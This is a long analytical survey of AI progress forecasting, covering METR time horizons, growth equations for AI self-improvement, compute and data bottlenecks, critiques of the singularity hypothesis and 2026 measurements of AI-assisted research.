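The second premise needs a measure of ability, and the most influential is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR estimates it in four steps:

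1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. Each model attempts every task several times.
4. Researchers fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

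The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and β is 1. The formula then gives an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

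METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

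The human times come from professionals who have about five years' experience on average but start with no knowledge of the project, so the fair comparison is with a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code well might do the same work much faster.

### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's first results showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon would multiply by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17 each year, respectively.

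The estimates for individual models were as follows. All but the last come from that revision:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
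| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The widening intervals reflect a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the revised set took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

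Statisticians and amateurs have checked these trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

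Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from data how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks can nearly do half-hour ones, whereas going from half an hour to five hours is much harder. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore took little improvement in ability. This can't explain the progress since then, which all took place at horizons above 30 minutes.

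### Whether abilities follow inputs

Time horizons and effective compute now both grow about tenfold a year, but the match is recent, so it supports the second premise less strongly than it appears to. Time horizons grew by only about 3.6 times a year over the longer period from 2019, while Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for inputs are averages over roughly the last decade. Ability has risen with inputs throughout, but the gain from a given increase in inputs has changed. Part of the reason may be reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in the coding tasks that METR mostly uses.

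The trend could still slow down, but forecasters who expected it to weaken have recently been wrong. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had just put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, the result is near the top of her range, though METR has since changed its tasks.

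Another doubt is whether exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in ability, a question that Genewein and colleagues leave open. If ability rose by one step each time effective compute grew tenfold, a ten-billion-fold increase in compute would add just ten steps. If ability were proportional to compute, it would also increase ten-billion-fold.

It is hard to tell which of these is happening, because nobody has a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts this with temperature, where one degree is always the same increase in heat. The same data on time horizons show exponential growth if we count hours and linear growth if we count doublings.

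Even linear growth would eventually bring AI to the level of ability needed to transform society. At one step a year, it would take as many years as there are steps remaining, whether that is three or thirty. Growth would also continue, though more slowly, if some of the inputs stopped growing. In the one-step-per-tenfold example, ability would rise by about 1.05 steps a year if all three input trends continued. If spending levelled off, it would rise by about 0.65 steps a year, which is 38% slower. If algorithms stopped improving as well, it would rise at about a sixth of the original pace.

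### Whether benchmarks measure useful ability

Even if measured abilities follow inputs, they may not be the abilities that matter. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job. An experienced employee knows far more about the work than METR's professionals did about its tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, and AI's horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. Real jobs are also messier, since they involve colleagues and aren't scored automatically. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

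The trend also appears outside METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and at work is huge and growing. He used general benchmark scores to estimate models' 80% time horizons, the length of tasks on which they succeed 80% of the time. He then compared these estimates with the same models' horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the real horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. His figures imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

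The tasks that employees hand over may explain part of this gap. If a fifth of them are impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect AI could succeed on only 80%, so an 80% horizon would be a poor measure of its ability. METR, by contrast, removes confusing tasks from its set. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models, for which he had little data, are far ahead.

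A constant 33-fold gap would put real work only about a year and a half behind the benchmarks, since 33 times is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. A growing gap would be more serious, because it would mean that usefulness doesn't closely follow measured ability. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is too little to establish a trend, but it is better evidence on this point than another benchmark would be.

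Models showed a weakness on METR's new open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results look like the correlation obstacle that Chalmers described. AI is improving very fast at work that a computer can check, but its judgement isn't clearly keeping up. Chalmers's reply was that programming ability needn't directly produce other abilities, as long as it helps a system build successors that have them. For example, a model with poor judgement might write the training software for one with better judgement. But somebody would still have to recognise good judgement to reward it, and models are bad at that now.

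### From ability to transformation

The third premise is hard to deny as stated, because "sufficiently able" can mean as able as necessary. If AI could cheaply do everything that scientists, managers and engineers do, few people would expect society to stay much the same. People disagree about how much ability is enough and how long the effects would take. Genewein and colleagues mention the view that even AGI may be a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet.

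One argument for a high threshold is that steps requiring people limit how much AI can speed up a job. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person must do the remaining tenth, the job gets done at most ten times as fast. Genewein and colleagues accept that tasks which still need people could become economic bottlenecks, but point out that this would increase the pressure to automate them. That pressure doesn't guarantee that automation will succeed, and slow adoption could delay the effects of even very capable AI.

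Unlike the first three premises, which are about how technology and society work, the fourth is partly about what people will decide to do. Past growth in computing power is poor evidence about whether governments will permit the next stage of development, since they may have had no reason to object to earlier stages.

### What follows if every premise holds

If all four premises are true, AI will eventually change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The premises don't imply infinite growth. They don't imply superintelligence either, which would require something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Predicting when the change will happen also requires estimates of how capable AI must become and how quickly it is approaching that level. And the premises can't show that the transition is unstoppable, because one of them is that nobody stops it.

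Several likely premises can still leave a conclusion uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives the first of the four premises an 80% chance, and gives each later one an 80% chance if those before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 41%. The conclusion is at least that likely, because transformative AI could also arrive by another route, such as a breakthrough in algorithms after spending had levelled off.

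The second premise is the most doubtful. Inputs will probably keep growing for several years, even if more slowly. The third premise is plausible if AI becomes capable enough, and the fourth isn't needed to say what the default outcome is. The argument then depends on whether more computing power and better algorithms will produce judgement and dependable work over months, as they have produced skill at tasks with checkable answers. If those abilities are improving at a similar pace but a few years behind, the argument still holds, but the transformation comes later. If they need something that larger inputs can't supply, AI could keep setting records for years without transforming much outside the fields where a computer can check the work.

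## Whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress

AI already does part of the work of building better AI, and this speeds up progress. Progress would run away only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. For that to happen, the supply of AI researchers has to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. Even then, slow training runs or a shortage of chips for experiments could hold progress back. Measurements from 2026 show that AI speeds up some parts of research enormously, but they don't settle whether progress will run away.

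### The growth equation

Models of self-improvement usually start from a single equation, in which A stands for how good AI is and dA/dt for how fast A is rising:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r sets how much better AI speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A<sup>r–1</sup>. When r is 1, this rate never changes and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the rate falls as AI improves. When r is above 1, the rate rises as AI improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from A = 1, the solutions look like this:

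| r | A after time t | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + kt | Linear |
| 0.5 | (1 + kt/2)<sup>2</sup> | Quadratic |
| 1 | e<sup>kt</sup> | Exponential |
| 2 | 1/(1 – kt) | Hyperbolic, infinite at t = 1/k |

Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1–r</sup> times as long as the one before, so if r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbola could describe a short period well, even though something would slow growth before A became infinite. AI might improve by many orders of magnitude during that period.

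### Where the exponent comes from

The value of r depends on how research works. Most recent models borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed this equation in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1–β</sup>

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ accounts for some researchers chasing the same ideas or getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time A doubles, the percentage by which the same researchers can improve it in a year falls by 24%.

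With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model slows down. AI researchers are different because their number can grow with A. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and C is the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then C times A, since AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

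dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ–β</sup>

so r = 1 + λ – β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers add more than the harder problems take away.

Here is one case on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is 0.6, computing power stays constant and the first doubling takes six months:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Effect of more researchers on the growth rate, per doubling | × 1.52 | × 1.52 |
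| Effect of harder ideas | × 0.76 | × 0.54 |
| Combined effect | × 1.15 | × 0.81 |
| Length of the first four doublings, in months | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 |
| Outcome | Infinite after 46 months | Ever slower growth |

AI progress can be fast even if it doesn't run away. In the slowing case, AI still becomes 32 times as efficient in about four years.

In this model, the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do so where that was more effective.

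Published values of r are easy to misread because writers use the letter for two different quantities. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's terms, this is λ divided by β. The threshold is still 1, but other values differ. By this definition, the two cases in the table have r values of 1.5 and 0.67. Without duplicated effort, an r of 3 in Forethought's sense would be 1.67 in the growth equation.

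Eth and Davidson guess that r, as they define it, has recently been between 1 and 4 for AI software. They base this partly on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which has a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of chips was expanding rapidly. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the data which side we are on.

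The starting speed may matter as much as the threshold. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a better model can't help with research until someone has designed and trained it. Ord calls the length of each cycle of improvement the generation time, and argues that this length determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

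If each round of AI improving AI takes a fixed time, there can be no singularity, in the sense of reaching infinity by a finite date. By any given date, there have been only a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, so the total is finite. Suppose each round takes six months and adds A<sup>2</sup> to AI's capability, A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never reaches infinity. In the continuous equation with the same rule, A reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

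For a mathematical singularity, the rounds must keep getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on fit into two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't fit into any finite time, because their sum grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding the same amount to A each time would be enough, provided that A has no ceiling.

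The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who work on faster computers and also run on them. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on, so that computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

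Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change its production:

| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |
| 10 | | 540 million |

The two processes are identical for almost four years. After that, the one with a minimum grows exponentially at 16-fold a year, which isn't far above the roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that AI developers already have. With a minimum of one month, growth would settle at about 4,000-fold a year. In practice, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether the equation has a singularity.

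Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. He therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over from people, continue for a while at a very high steady rate, and eventually level off.

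If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity then becomes the normal case. Such growth is impossible in the equation with A<sup>r</sup>, because any r above 1 produces a singularity.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, developers could make the next model ten times as large and still train it in a third of the time. This would work for several generations, but each model would be somewhat less capable than if developers had trained it for longer.

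What A measures also matters. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, could in theory become infinite. Ord points out that this would only mean the model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

### Whether research can outgrow its chips

AI systems that do AI research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. A software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays the same, is possible only if more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

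Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like gas and electric heating. If it is below 1, they are complements, and at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows how far extra researchers would raise total research effort if the supply of chips stayed the same and both inputs had equal weight:

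| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the growth model. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

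Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of –0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

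Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

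If σ is just below 1, though, a limited supply of chips would prevent a mathematical singularity but not a dramatic speed-up. With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort about 300-fold if σ is 0.89, compared with twofold if σ is 0.5.

Whether AI research leads to runaway progress depends heavily on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This supports the case for runaway progress, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage, such as running a thousand small experiments with the computing power of one large one, speeds up research without changing whether progress runs away. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments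 from small ones.

### Amdahl's law

The speed of research also depends on its slowest steps. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 – p) + p/s)

Imagine a research project that takes 100 hours: 60 for writing code, 25 for waiting while experiments run and 15 for deciding what to try. If AI writes the code 20 times as fast, the project takes 43 hours, a speed-up of 2.3 times. Instant coding would raise this only to 2.5. If AI both codes and makes decisions 20 times as fast, the project takes just under 29 hours. However good AI gets at coding and deciding, the project can't go more than four times as fast while the experiments take 25 hours.

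According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, human review became the bottleneck as the company's model Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic then had Claude review every change as well. It later calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The law, like a σ of zero, assumes a fixed mix of work. Researchers who can think and code quickly may change the mix, for example by planning more carefully and running fewer experiments. If the team in the example halved its experiments, the project would take about 16 hours, a sixfold speed-up. Bottlenecks therefore limit how much any particular way of working can speed up, but the limit changes when people find a different way to work.

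### Thorstad's objections

The most thorough philosophical case against runaway progress is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. He considers that an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have not produced the extraordinary evidence it needs.

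One of Thorstad's examples is a well-known 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. The fit was good at the time, but growth later slowed. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which links intelligence to the ability to design AI. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person who designed nothing important. This comparison is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with a talent for designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have done his work.

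These criticisms are fair. They show that Chalmers didn't establish the thesis, though not that it is false.

Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research effort as that research became 18 times less productive.

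The growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Harder ideas slow progress only if they get harder faster than research effort grows. Moore's law is an awkward example for Thorstad. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while by his own figures the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, or about 25 doublings. The periods don't match exactly, but that is around six doublings of transistor count for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of 1 on Forethought's definition. Eth and Davidson report about seven for computing hardware. Progress in chip-making hasn't run away because the researchers were people, whose numbers didn't automatically grow as chips improved.

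His next two objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits, either of which could stop growth even if nothing else did. They are strong objections to growth over many orders of magnitude, but they don't imply that growth will stop soon.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years. But as with time horizons, how fast performance seems to grow depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises steadily has odds of beating a fixed opponent that grow exponentially.

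*Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, defends the singularity hypothesis by dividing it into a weak and a strong version. It argues that the weak version is much easier to support than the strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Similarly, the abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

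Some of the disagreement is about λ. A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's draft objected that a thousand copies of an AI would share the same blind spots, so they would not be worth a thousand different people. The reply was that hiring also has diminishing returns, because a company that keeps recruiting has to settle for weaker candidates, while every copy of a brilliant engineer is brilliant. Both points seem right, but nobody knows which effect is larger, because no company has yet had a thousand AIs that do research as well as its best people.

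Thorstad shows that nobody should assume AI will become thousands of times as intelligent as people within a few years. But his arguments do little to rule out a more modest acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In November 2025, El Louadi could still argue in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement. Gains in experiments had been modest and had levelled off after one or two rounds, and every major new design had come from human researchers. He also noted that yearly gains on a popular knowledge test had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose. The smaller gains are poor evidence of diminishing returns, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains had to shrink as models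 approached that limit. Only part of the rest of his case still holds. AI still needs people to build its successors, but it now does a much larger share of the work.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a survey of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects that this estimate was also too high.

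The company also gives each new model the same programming exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because the exercise starts with code that leaves a lot of room for improvement, while people have already spent years optimising the company's real training software.

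Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

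In all these moments the researcher had chosen badly, which made a high score easier to get. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers on more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of their decisions were bad. Because the models were compared on the same questions, the rise from 51% to 64% still suggests that their judgement is improving, though much more slowly than their ability to speed up code.

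In another project, Anthropic asked a team of AI agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

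OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of everyday work. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that required writing complex code to run finished models.

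Doubling the success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Even if all research consisted of tasks like these and AI took no time on the ones it completed, Amdahl's law implies that research would have been only 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.85 times as fast in October. Employees also chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could have risen because they learned to pick tasks that suit AI, even if the agents hadn't improved. It could also understate the improvement if employees began handing over harder tasks.

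None of these results gives a value for r. They show that AI makes researchers more productive, which could be a one-time gain that leaves progress faster but steady. Runaway progress requires each new generation of AI to shorten the time until the next. To test this, researchers would have to track how quickly software improves with computing power held constant, and how long each generation takes to build. Company-wide productivity figures aren't enough, because they combine the effect of AI with the effects of more chips and more staff.

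Even with good measurements, it might not be possible to predict whether progress will run away. Ord shows that accelerating growth over a limited period neither proves nor rules out an explosion, since the outcome depends on what happens at levels of ability that no AI has reached yet. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten points a month, progress would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Near the threshold, differences in λ and β too small to measure would determine whether progress speeds up or gradually slows down.

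## What could make AI progress slow or level off

AI has improved quickly partly because companies multiply the money, chips and electricity they put into it every year, and they can't do that for much longer. Growth in computing power will probably slow between about 2028 and 2031, unless AI first makes the economy grow much faster. AI would still improve after that, because chips and algorithms would keep getting better. Progress would level off only if there were another obstacle, such as AI needing an ability that today's training methods can't produce.

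### Slowdown, plateau, ceiling and funding collapse

People who say that AI has "hit a wall" may mean any of four events:

| Event | What happens | What it would look like in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Abilities keep rising, but at a lower rate | Time horizons double every year instead of every few months |
| Plateau | The best systems barely improve for years | New models do no better than old ones, even on tests with plenty of room for improvement |
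| Ceiling | More of the same inputs can't push abilities past some level | Each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller gain, whichever company tries it |
| Funding collapse | Investors stop paying for expansion | Chip orders and data-centre construction fall first, and progress on benchmarks weakens later |

If AI abilities level off, they haven't necessarily reached a ceiling. A shortage of chips could also keep them flat for a few years, until new factories opened.

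As of November 2026, the index tracked in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* showed no slowdown. The index combines many benchmarks, which makes it a better guide to progress than a single test, where scores flatten as they approach 100%. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability had gained about 6 points a year.

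A ceiling could still be close. Ord describes growth towards a ceiling K with the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA – kA<sup>2</sup>/K

While ability A is far below K, the second term is tiny and growth looks exponential. When A reaches a tenth of K, the growth rate is 10% lower than at the start, a change too small to detect with measurements as rough as time horizons. When A reaches half of K, the growth rate has halved. A grows from a tenth of K to half of K in only 3.2 of the original doubling times. If ability initially doubles every 3.6 months, the slowdown goes from undetectable to a halved growth rate in less than a year.

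### Training data

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow AI's progress beyond human level: shortages of data, shortages of money and natural resources, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder, an inability to form new concepts, the difficulty of scoring superhuman work, and deliberate slowdown. The first six could happen without anyone choosing them. For each of the seven, they name something that might counteract it and consider the outcome an open question.

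The data problem comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

An older estimate, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. Including images, video and sound, it estimated that developers would have 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> calculations. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, would allow about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 2026. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year,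 as they have since 2020, data would run short in about 2028 on the low estimate and 2033 on the high one.

The raw count may overstate how much useful text there is, because much text adds little to what a model can learn from other text. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* gave the example of 10,000 descriptions of different churches. They look diverse, but a model learning to work out what a building is for learns roughly the same thing from each one.

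However, models can produce training data themselves. A model can spend extra computing power searching for good answers, and the developer can train the next version on the best of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess and Go this way, with no human games to copy. Training models on their own output over and over without this selection makes them worse. Simulations and reinforcement learning also turn computing power into data. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training now use about as much computing power as pretraining, or more. They conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without blocking it.

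This remedy works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, unlike a business strategy or a philosophical argument. Ord warns that performance may plateau where answers can't be verified, even with unlimited computing power. Data limits could therefore produce a partial plateau, in which AI kept improving at mathematics and code while its judgement stayed about the same.

### Electricity and chips

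According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes.

A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer, and that a major upgrade to a chip factory also takes around two years. If a company finished each tenfold expansion before starting the next, its capacity could grow about 3.2-fold a year if each expansion took two years, but only about 1.8-fold a year if each took four.

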